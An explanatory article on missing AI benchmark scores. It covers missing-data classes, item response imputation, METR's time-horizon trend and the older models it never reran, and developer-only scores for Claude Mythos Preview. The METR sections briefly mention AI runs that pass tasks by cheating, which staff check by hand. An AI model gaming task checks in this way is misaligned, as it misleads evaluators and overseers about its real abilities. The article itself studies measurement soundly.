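# Missing evaluations in AI benchmark data and the methods for filling them

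## Why the record of AI benchmark scores has gaps

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for marking the answers. Researchers give the same tasks to different AI models and compare their scores, usually the percentage of tasks done correctly. Some benchmarks consist of a few hundred exam questions, while others require a model to repair faults in real software or find its way around a website. These results can be combined in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, where each cell holds a score or is empty. Measuring how fast AI has improved over several years requires such a table, because no single benchmark lasts that long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks saturate, meaning the best models get nearly everything right, within years or even months of their introduction.

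Most cells in a table of AI models and their benchmark scores are empty. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered public results from developers' releases and leaderboards for BenchPress, their tool for predicting missing scores. In May 2026, their raw table covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks. Only 4,493 of its 59,408 cells held a score, a fill rate of 7.6%. The average model had scores on about 24 benchmarks, and the average benchmark had scores from about 14 models. Merging near-duplicate rows and columns left the fill rate at 7.6%.

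The fill rate, the share of model-benchmark pairs that have a score, depends a good deal on which models and benchmarks the table includes. Each obscure benchmark with only three scores adds a nearly empty column, and dropping models and benchmarks with few scores raises the rate. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, examined a different, smaller collection of 165 models and 36 benchmarks and found scores for 15% of the pairs. They also found that 59% of all pairs of models had no benchmark in common and so could not be compared directly, which is more telling than the fill rate.

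### Where the empty cells come from

The most obvious cause is money. Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that evaluating a modern model can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K2.5 model with 43 benchmark results, but even that many would fill only about a seventh of a 316-cell row. The raw BenchPress table has 54,915 empty cells. At a hypothetical average of $100 each, filling them would cost about $5.5 million, and nobody has a reason to pay for most of them. Evaluators also commonly run expensive models on fewer benchmarks, according to *Data*, a Stanford University textbook chapter on measuring AI systems.

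Scores are also missing because models and benchmarks come out at different times. Nobody could have tested a 2023 model at its release on a benchmark written in 2025, so someone would have to go back and add the score later, which is called backfilling. There is little incentive to backfill, because developers typically compare a new model with only a few competitors when they announce it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that developers often report newer models on different benchmarks from older ones. In a table with models and benchmarks both sorted by date, the filled cells will tend to lie in a band near the diagonal, where the model and benchmark are of similar age.

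Some missing scores can't be filled in later because the model is no longer available. Anyone can still download GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and run it on a test written this year. But the developer of a closed model keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and sells access, so outsiders can test the model only while the developer allows it. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) tried to run 18 leading models on a large collection of test items, but 47,521 of the 1,106,964 model-and-item pairs (4.29%) have no score. This was partly due to "checkpoint unavailability", according to the paper, a checkpoint being one saved version of a model. These gaps remained even though the project was paid for and the models were current. Closed models are also missing from any benchmark that has to run on the tester's own machine, according to the Stanford chapter.

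Gaps also arise because developers and researchers choose which results to publish. Much of the public record consists of self-reported scores, where a model's own developer decides which results to announce. Academic authors have the same freedom. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes the public tables as collections in which each paper reports its method on a chosen subset of the standard datasets. These choices can be innocent, since page limits, fashion and habit all push testers towards the famous benchmarks, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented in their own table. But the Stanford chapter also lists a pattern that is harder to excuse, in which models go untested on benchmarks where people expect them to do poorly.

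Finally, some evaluations are hardly worth running because the model would score near 0% or 100%, the benchmark's floor and ceiling, where scores do little to separate one model from another. Ho and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on it, although GPT-2 is much more capable. At the other end, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, would probably both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is instead about 25%, the score expected from pure guessing.

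A missing score often has several of these causes. For example, an old closed model may have no score on a new, hard benchmark because the benchmark came out after the model, the developer has since shut the model down, and people expect it to score near zero anyway.

### Three kinds of missing data

The statistical significance of a missing score depends on whether the reason it is missing is related to what the score would have been. The standard classification of missing data, developed by the statistician Donald Rubin, has three classes based on this relationship.

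Data are missing completely at random when the chance that a cell is empty does not depend on any score in the table, recorded or missing. A network connection that drops during a test run could cause such a gap. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found an apparent case in the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of freely downloadable models. Of its 4,576 models, 181 lacked complete results. Kearns found no relationship between these gaps and model size, publication date or overall performance, and excluded the 181 models. That was reasonable, though this kind of check cannot test whether the gaps are related to the missing scores themselves.

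Data are missing at random when the chance that a value is missing may depend on the recorded data but, given those data, does not depend on the missing value itself. Despite the name, the gaps can follow a strong pattern. *Principled missing data methods for researchers* gives the example of a calculus course. Students with low marks on the first test are more likely to drop out before the last one, so the final marks are missing mostly for weak students. These marks are missing at random if, among students with the same first mark, dropping out is unrelated to how they would have done on the last test.

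LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark that keeps adding new contest problems. The Stanford chapter records results for 72 models on 1,055 problems, with 88.8% of the cells filled. The rest are empty because evaluators tested older models on earlier versions with 713 or 880 problems. The chapter treats this as a violation of missing at random because newer models tend to be more capable, so the pattern of gaps carries information. That seems too strict. The pattern rules out missing *completely* at random, but a model's date determines which version it was tested on, and that date is recorded. Among models of the same date, nobody skipped the later problems because of how a particular model would have done on them.

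Scores are missing not at random when the chance that a score is missing depends on its value, even after accounting for all the recorded data. Suppose three models would each average 50% on a test over many attempts, but on a single attempt they score 44%, 50% and 56% by chance. The first model's developer leaves its score out of the announcement because it is low. Readers see only 50% and 56%, which average 53%, and can't tell from the empty cell whether the first model was ever tested.

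The class of a gap can therefore depend on what the laboratory knew. If a laboratory skips a benchmark because its model's published scores elsewhere suggest a poor result, the gap is missing at random, since the scores that explain it are in the table. If the laboratory ran the test privately and left the benchmark out of its announcement because it disliked the score, the gap is missing not at random. Outside readers cannot tell the two cases apart from the gap alone.

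### When a fit may ignore the gaps

Fitting a statistical model to a score table means finding the values of some unknowns (how capable each model is, how hard each benchmark is) that make the filled cells most probable. The temptation is to use the filled cells and forget the rest, and often that is correct. Write θ for the unknowns that govern the scores and ψ for the unknowns that govern which cells get filled. If the gaps are missing at random, the probability of the whole record, scores and pattern of gaps together, splits into a product:

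P(filled scores and pattern of gaps) = P(filled scores; θ) × P(pattern of gaps, given the filled scores; ψ)

The second factor does not contain θ, so the θ that maximises the first factor also maximises the whole product, and the analyst can leave the second factor out. Statisticians call such gaps ignorable. *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness* states the conditions as missing at random plus distinctness, which means that θ and ψ are separate quantities and knowing one does not determine the other. Distinctness is a little doubtful for AI, because stronger models are tested more and the number of filled cells in a row is therefore a clue to strength. Ignoring that clue mainly reduces precision, though, as long as the gaps are missing at random.

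When scores are missing not at random, the likelihood no longer separates into one part for the scores and another for the pattern of gaps, because that pattern depends on the unobserved scores. The analyst then needs an explicit model of why scores are missing, and has to build it case by case, according to *Two-stage maximum likelihood approach for item-level missing data in regression*.

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* describes an unsuccessful attempt to model which benchmark scores get reported, using data from Papers with Code, a website that collected results from machine-learning papers. The method, named after the economist James Heckman, fits two equations together, one for the score and one for whether the score appears at all. It then estimates ρ, the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. A positive ρ would mean that reported results are better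 than a model's other scores predict. Of 13 fits, 8 ended with ρ at plus or minus 1, the limits of its range, which is a common sign that the method cannot separate its two equations. Among the others, one pair of image-recognition tests gave 0.87 and a machine-translation set gave −0.90. The paper presents these numbers as a caution, not an estimate. A better estimate would need a variable that affects whether a score is reported but not the score itself, and the paper suggests conference page limits and dataset release dates. Until someone tries that, even the direction of the bias in this record is unsettled, however likely it seems that authors prefer to publish flattering numbers.

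### The item response curve

To say anything about an empty cell, one needs a rule that connects it with the filled ones. The usual rule comes from educational testing, where examiners had the same trouble long before AI researchers did: pupils sit different papers in different years, and someone has to put them all on one scale. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, argue that these methods carry over directly to AI benchmarks. An item response model is a statistical model in which the chance of success depends on the ability of the test-taker and on the difficulty and slope of the test. In the version that Ho and colleagues apply to whole benchmarks it reads:

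score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Capability is a single number for the AI model, and difficulty is a number on the same scale for the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the expected score changes around that point. With a slope of 1, a model one, two or three units above the difficulty should score 73%, 88% or 95%, and a model the same distances below it should score 27%, 12% or 5%. The curve is steep for a benchmark whose tasks are about equally hard and shallow for one that mixes easy and very hard tasks.

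Inverting the formula turns scores into positions on the scale. With a slope of 1, a score p implies that capability minus difficulty equals ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of success.

### A worked example with two benchmarks

Take two benchmarks, A and B, both with a slope of 1. The scale has no natural zero, so one has to be chosen, and here benchmark A gets a difficulty of 0. (Ho and colleagues do the same with WinoGrande.)

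An old model scores 50% on benchmark A. On the curve, a score of 50% means that the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, which is 0 for A, so the model's capability is also 0. The old model has no score on benchmark B because B did not exist yet.

A year later a second model scores 88% on A and 27% on B. Its 88% on A puts it two units above A's difficulty, so its capability is 2. Its 27% on B puts it one unit below B's difficulty, so B's difficulty is 3. A linking model is one that has scores on both an older and a newer benchmark, which puts the two on one scale.

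Another year later, a new model scores 73% on B, and nobody runs it on A. A score of 73% puts its capability one unit above B's difficulty of 3, at 3 + 1 = 4.

The old model's capability is 0 and B's difficulty is 3, so its estimated score on B is σ(0 − 3), or about 5%. Likewise, the new model's estimated score on A is σ(4 − 0), or about 98%. Estimating empty cells from the filled ones in this way is called imputation.

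| | Benchmark A (difficulty 0) | Benchmark B (difficulty 3) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | empty, imputed 5% | 0 |
| Linking model, one year later | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New model, two years later | empty, imputed 98% | 73% | 4 |

The old model and the new model have no benchmark in common, like the majority of pairs in the count by Helm and colleagues, yet the scale puts them four units apart. A plain average of the available scores would be a poor substitute. If the linking model had taken only B, its average would be 27%, and it would rank below the old model, which scored 50% on the easier test. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) tested this on simulated data from four fields, with biased gaps and tests of unequal difficulty. In the worst conditions, the rank correlation between the order by simple average and the true order (1 would be perfect agreement)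 fell from 1.000 to 0.242, while an item response model stayed at 0.993 or above. The simulated data probably favored the item response model more than real benchmarks would. The direction of the result still makes sense, because the item response model, unlike the average, accounts for which tests each row contains.

### How much rests on the linking model

The 5% is an estimate; nobody tested the old model on B. It adds no information about the old model, because the only data it uses about that model is the 50% on A. Entering 5% in the empty cell and fitting again would give the same capability of 0, but the fill rate would rise from four cells in six to five in six, making the table look better supported than it is.

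Only the linking model connects the estimates on A and B, because it has scores on both. Without it, the old model has a score only on A and the new model only on B. B's difficulty could then be 0, 3 or 10, with the new model's ability at 1, 4 or 11 respectively, and each pair of values would reproduce the remaining scores perfectly. Ho and colleagues say that in practice the method needs enough models on each benchmark and enough overlap between benchmarks.

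A linking model with unusual scores distorts the estimates for other models. Suppose some of A's questions had leaked into its training data, and that it would have scored 80% on A without the leak. Its capability is then about 1.4 instead of 2, B's difficulty is 2.4 instead of 3, and the old model's imputed score rises from 5% to 8%. The new model's capability drops from 4 to 3.4 although none of its own scores has changed, and a trend line through these models would change too. A linking model that was unusually good at B's subject would cause similar errors in the opposite direction. The formula assumes that one number can represent everything a model can do, which Ho and colleagues concede is false but adopt for simplicity.

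The assumption about slopes matters as much. The example assumed that B's slope is 1. If it were 0.5, the linking model's 27% would put B's difficulty at 4, the new model's capability would be 6, and the old model's imputed score on B would be 12%. The scores in the table fit both versions equally well. With the slopes fixed, there are four unknowns (three capabilities and B's difficulty) and four filled cells, so the curve fits exactly and no scores are left to test it. Estimating B's slope as well makes five unknowns for four cells. A second linking model would add one unknown, its capability, and two scores, which would be enough to determine the slope. A third would begin to test how well the curve fits.

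The accuracy of the link also depends on where the linking model's scores fall on the curve. An increase from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.04 units of capability, while an increase from 98% to 99% corresponds to 0.7 units. Near the top, one lucky answer on a 100-question test can therefore shift the whole scale by a third of what the example counted as a year's progress. The same happens near the floor, where many models score on a newly written benchmark. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the hardest recent benchmarks are probably too high because most of the available scores lie on the flat part of the curve. The best linking models have middling scores on both tests, but there may be no such models when a benchmark is much harder than its predecessor.

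If the old model still exists, evaluators can fix this by running it on B. A result of 12% instead of 5% would look like a small error on the score scale, but it would be the first number in the table that tests the assumed slope.

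## METR's time-horizon series and the older models it never reran

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. It publishes a chart of "time horizons" for AI models from GPT-2 (2019) onwards. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR expects it to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR has since published shorter doubling times, but how much shorter depends partly on older models that it never retested after replacing the set of tasks.

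### From task times to a trend line

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (two hours, for times of one hour and four hours). According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, people earned extra for speed or success, and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. Where METR has no usable human time, a researcher estimates one. METR uses human time because it predicts AI success well, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported.

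Each AI model then attempts every task six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results, which METR set out in a note of March 2026:

chance of success = σ(slope × (log(horizon) − log(task length)))

This is almost the item response curve, with the logarithm of human time in place of the difficulty. One difference is that the slope belongs to the AI model, not the test. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 (using natural logarithms), a model should solve 70% of 15-minute tasks and 30% of four-hour tasks. It should solve 80% of tasks that take about six minutes, which is its 80% time horizon. These times are how long the tasks take humans, and the AI itself usually takes much less time.

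METR bases each task's difficulty on how long it takes people, so it doesn't need linking models. It fits each AI model separately, so leaving one out doesn't change the others' horizons. A missing model matters only when METR fits the frontier trend, a line through the models that were the best on record when released. METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.

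### The models that dropped out

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its task suite and of the software that runs it. The suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because they were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to pass by cheating. Of the 33 models that had a time horizon from the old suite, Time Horizon 1.0, METR then ran only 14 on the new one.

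METR gave three reasons for leaving the others out. Some models were no longer publicly available. Others, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed major changes to the scaffold, the program that lets a model use tools and carry out a task step by step. And some had been far from the frontier when they came out, so a new value was unlikely to change the trend. METR did run o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 on the new tasks, using its old software, before OpenAI withdrew them.

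As a result, no model from before 2023 has a value on the new suite. METR filled the hole by building a hybrid trend, which takes the old suite's values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and the new suite's values for everything later. These are the horizons of nine models that held the record when they came out, as METR had them in January 2026:

| Model | Released | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|---|
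| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | not rerun |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | not rerun |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | not rerun |
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
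| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The hybrid trend had the same 196-day doubling time as the old suite's trend, though its points fit a straight line slightly less closely. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because both trends use the same values for the three oldest models. The time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions, the models closest to those three in age, fell by 35% and 57% on the new suite.

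A straight line fitted to the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and the new values for the other six models gives a doubling time of 186 days, near METR's figure. If the horizons of those three older models had also fallen by 40%, the doubling time would be 174 days, about 6% shorter. The real change would probably be smaller, since all 73 added tasks came from HCAST, a collection of longer software tasks, while a horizon of a few seconds depends on the very short tasks.

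In a note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors similarly concluded that the slope hardly changes whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. The long trend covers a factor of roughly 10,000 in task length, so a twofold or threefold error at one end is tolerable, but it wouldn't be in a trend covering only two or three years.

### Window, suite or real change

METR calculated the doubling time for three starting dates:

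| Models released since | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (hybrid) |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

From a horizon of about five hours in November 2025, a doubling time of 196 days gives about 20 hours by the end of 2026, while one of 89 days gives more than 110. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster torn between the recent pace and the long-run one settled on a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026. The next month, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, already had a horizon of about 12 hours.

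Most of the fall in doubling time from 196 to 89 days comes from dropping the models from before 2024, which shortens it to 109 days on the old task suite. Switching to the new suite then shortens it to 89.

METR fitted its old trend to 17 frontier models and its new one to 11, so the two aren't quite comparable. The six models in the table with both values allow a stricter comparison. A straight line through their old values gives a doubling time of 172 days, and a line through their new values gives 137. That is a fifth shorter, the same proportion as in METR's own figures for models since 2023, so the different choice of models explains little of the gap. Most of the gap comes from GPT-4. Replacing only the two GPT-4 values with the new ones shortens the doubling time from 172 days to 145.

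The change of software explains little of this. METR ran three models on the new tasks with both programs and got time horizons of 6, 56 and 116 minutes with the old one and 5, 57 and 119 with the new one. The remaining explanation is the change in tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and accepts the shift because it considers the new suite better overall. It also notes that the new doubling time lies inside the old one's margin of error, but concedes that this is limited reassurance, because the margin reflects how much the result could vary with an entirely new set of tasks and the two suites share most of theirs.

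It is harder to tell whether the window reflects a real speed-up. On the old suite, time horizons doubled every 203 days on average from GPT-2 to the first GPT-4, and every 115 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. The new suite gives 113 days for the latter pair. A trend based on two models is crude, but the two suites agree here. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the speed-up as real and puts growth at about ten times a year, compared with three times before 2024. It expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

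The time scale itself is one reason for doubt. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty does rise steadily over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is not much harder for an AI model than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

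GPT-4 was at the bottom of that flat stretch in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past the top of it by early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in between may have come from the stretch being easy to cross. That can't explain the pace after February 2025, when the record models already had time horizons above 30 minutes. For those models, the uncertainty is whether METR has the right lengths for its long tasks.

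### Few long tasks, and fewer human times

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. The old suite had 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and the new one has 31. METR has measured human times for only 5 of those 31, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. The project is therefore missing human measurements as well as model results.

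With the extra tasks, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one. But no task is longer than 30 hours, and the best models were soon close to that limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as "now nearly saturated". In April, the newsletter Understanding AI explained that Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could hardly put an upper bound on its ability, and nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the previous months was real or a statistical artifact.

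The estimated task lengths are noisy. In a March 2026 note, METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Overestimated tasks are overrepresented among those with the longest recorded lengths, which makes the strongest models look better than they are. One correction METR tried suggests that the best models' 50% horizons are about 30% too high, but METR could not rule out any overestimate from zero to 60%.

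Whether there was a speed-up in 2025 depends on where in that range the true value lies. If Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes should be 30% lower, the doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards becomes 144 days instead of 113, which is still much shorter than the 203 days before GPT-4. If it should be 60% lower, the doubling time becomes 250 days and there is no speed-up. The second case is unlikely because METR's range describes the strongest models of March 2026, and its correction made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. But METR's note on limitations also includes a warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author, that most of the longer tasks have no human times, so a systematic error there could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

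Excluding failed attempts causes a bias in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human times, so it doesn't count the time of a person who gives up after seven hours. These times are missing not at random, because people are more likely to fail at long tasks. METR says it ignores failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

Another LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), put the failures back in, and the horizons rose by 28–47%. The analysis also allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A bias that applies equally to all models shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could change if the bias grows with task length, for example if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler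 lacked the data to test that.

### A penalty that pulled on the newest models

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Until then the procedure had included regularisation, a penalty meant to keep estimates from becoming extreme when there is little data. The penalty grew with the square of the slope, so it pulled every slope towards zero and made every curve slightly flatter than the results justified.

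A flatter curve matters a lot if most of a model's results lie on one side of its 50% point. If the model has plenty of passes and failures on both sides, the slope matters little, because the results fix where the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a strong model solves 60% of six-hour tasks, and the suite has almost nothing longer. With a slope of 0.6, the curve falls to 50% at about 12 hours. With a slope of 0.5, it passes through the same 60% at six hours but crosses 50% at 13.5 hours, even though the model's results are the same. For a weak model, whose results are mostly failures, the same flattening moves the crossing point towards shorter tasks.

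The penalty therefore raised the newest horizons and lowered the oldest, which made the trend slightly too steep. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. For Opus 4.5, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports about 4.9 hours from METR's data file in October 2026, compared with 5.3 hours in January. The January doubling times predate the correction, but it would change them little. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut in a horizon equals about a month of progress. Lowering Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% changes the doubling time of the six-model line from 137 to 140 days.

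METR also fitted the same results in other reasonable ways. It tried one common slope for all models, a ceiling of 99.5% on the chance of success, curves with thicker tails, and smoothing methods that assume no formula. For recent models, these alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

Much of the sensitivity comes from the easiest tasks. When a strong model occasionally fails a trivial task, the failure makes the standard curve shallower, which raises the model's estimated 50% horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record to show it passing every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the record had improved.

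| How METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve after the correction | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours |
| One slope for all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Standard curve, corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

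METR tested the curves by hiding one family of similar tasks at a time and checking how well each curve predicted the hidden results. Curves that shared one slope across all models predicted best. METR's standard method estimates a separate slope for every model, and this result suggests the suite has too few tasks to do that.

The drop for private tasks has a different cause. METR publishes the prompts and solutions of about 15% of its tasks, and without those the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, while most other models change by 5 to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the solutions. The difference comes almost entirely from the five tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems. Opus 4.6 passed one of them on every attempt, and Opus 4.5 had never passed it. METR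 takes this as a sign that a handful of tasks can move a horizon considerably, and still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of the choice of curve.

All these alternatives put Opus 4.6's horizon within its very wide confidence interval, and they change the trend much less than they change that horizon. The largest cut that any alternative curve gave for a recent model was 35%. If Opus 4.5's horizon were cut by that much, the doubling time in the six-model line would rise from 137 to 143 days, and the long trend would barely change.

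### Which models METR measures

METR tells readers not to treat *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running list of results, as a complete record of the most capable models. The main reason is limited capacity. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because staff have to set up the model, choose a scaffold, launch about 1,000 runs and check by hand those that look like cheating. For openly downloadable models, METR also has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no copy of the private tasks. It gives priority to evaluations that bear on the risks of AI acting autonomously, and sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity.

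The list kept up fairly well in the first months of 2026. METR added Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models that had no horizon. When Metavert read the data file on 6 October, the last logged update was still the one from May.

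These gaps can affect a trend in different ways. If METR skips a release because its staff are busy, the gap is unrelated to how the model would have scored. But METR's policy is to publish only values it is confident in, and with this suite it was not fully confident in any value above 16 hours. Stronger models are therefore more likely to lack a usable number, so their scores are missing not at random. A line through the remaining models would tend to understate recent progress.

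Some commentators fill these gaps by extrapolating from the capability scores of Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the resulting estimates greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in real research work. The objection is partly to METR's tasks, which are tidier than most jobs, and it would also apply to a measured horizon.

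On 20 November 2026, METR replaced the estimates that had exceeded the range of its scale, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is still doubling roughly every 110 days.

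This gives a rough check on the competing doubling times. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, a little over nine months after Claude Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours, doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days would have put the frontier at about 13, 22 and 44 hours respectively by then. The fastest trend came closest to a working week, which is about 40 hours. But the comparison joins values from two suites, as the hybrid trend did, and the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, as Faisal also notes. If those estimates are too high, part of the apparent growth between the two models comes from errors in the task times.

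## Claude Mythos Preview and the scores only a developer can produce

METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, though its tasks were too short to measure the model's abilities precisely, and most other evaluators couldn't test it at all. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public, because it could find unknown security holes in software and often write working attacks on them with little human help. Outsiders needed Anthropic's permission to run the tests for which the model had no score. On tests that nobody else could run, the only score is the one in Anthropic's system card, the report in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks.

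### Who ran which tests

Access went mainly to the vetted companies and open-source projects in Project Glasswing, which use the model to secure their own systems. This work produces patched software rather than benchmark scores.

METR and Epoch AI both tested the model before release, and Anthropic says it took their findings into account in its risk assessment. Anthropic also gave an early version to other partners for open-ended tests of AI research. One outside test used an unpublished machine-learning task. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five ideas behind the solution, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement the same four. Anthropic considers the result a lower bound, since the model had little time for experiments. The test is independent evidence, but it adds little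 to a score table because it covers only two models and nobody else can run the private task on others.

The system card's scores on public cybersecurity benchmarks come from Anthropic's own tests. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known weaknesses in open-source software. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks and reports a score of 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also ran 35 of the 40 hacking-contest challenges in Cybench and reports that the model solved every one on all ten attempts. A perfect score does little to place the model on a scale, and Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about its best models.

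The Cybench scores are also hard to compare over time because they come from slightly different tests. The notes in Microsoft's *benchpress score matrix*, the data behind BenchPress, describe a Cybench score from Anthropic that covers 39 challenges. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used 35, citing limits in its infrastructure. It also warns that its numbers may not match earlier ones, because it had found grading errors that marked correct solutions as wrong.

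Epoch AI later used public evidence to partly check Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and concludes that the model was a major advance in building exploits, the programs that turn a weakness into an attack. Most of these benchmarks measure exploit building, so they are weaker evidence for Anthropic's other claim, that the model was also much better at finding weaknesses.

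### Anthropic's private index

Anthropic also placed Mythos Preview on a general scale of capability, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It built the AECI from the code for the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch's item response model of many benchmarks, and added its own data. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Anthropic counts the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two models, so the number of distinct models is slightly lower.

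Most of the rows therefore come from Epoch's data, which cover many developers' models on public benchmarks. Most of the columns come from Anthropic's data, which cover mainly Claude models on benchmarks that outsiders can't see. Anthropic says only a small number of models and evaluations connect the two datasets.

Suppose the internal tests place three Claude models one unit apart, and only the middle one has also taken a public test, which has a difficulty of 5 and a slope of 1. If the middle model scored 55% on the public test, the three models' estimated capabilities are 4.2, 5.2 and 6.2. If it scored 65%, perhaps because someone used a better prompt, they are 4.6, 5.6 and 6.6. A rival at 5.4 would be ahead of the middle Claude model in the first case and behind it in the second, so their order depends on that one public score.

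Anthropic therefore warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. The weak link affects comparisons among Claude models less, because all three models' scores moved together and stayed one unit apart. It affects a ratio of two growth rates even less, because stretching the whole scale multiplies both rates by the same factor.

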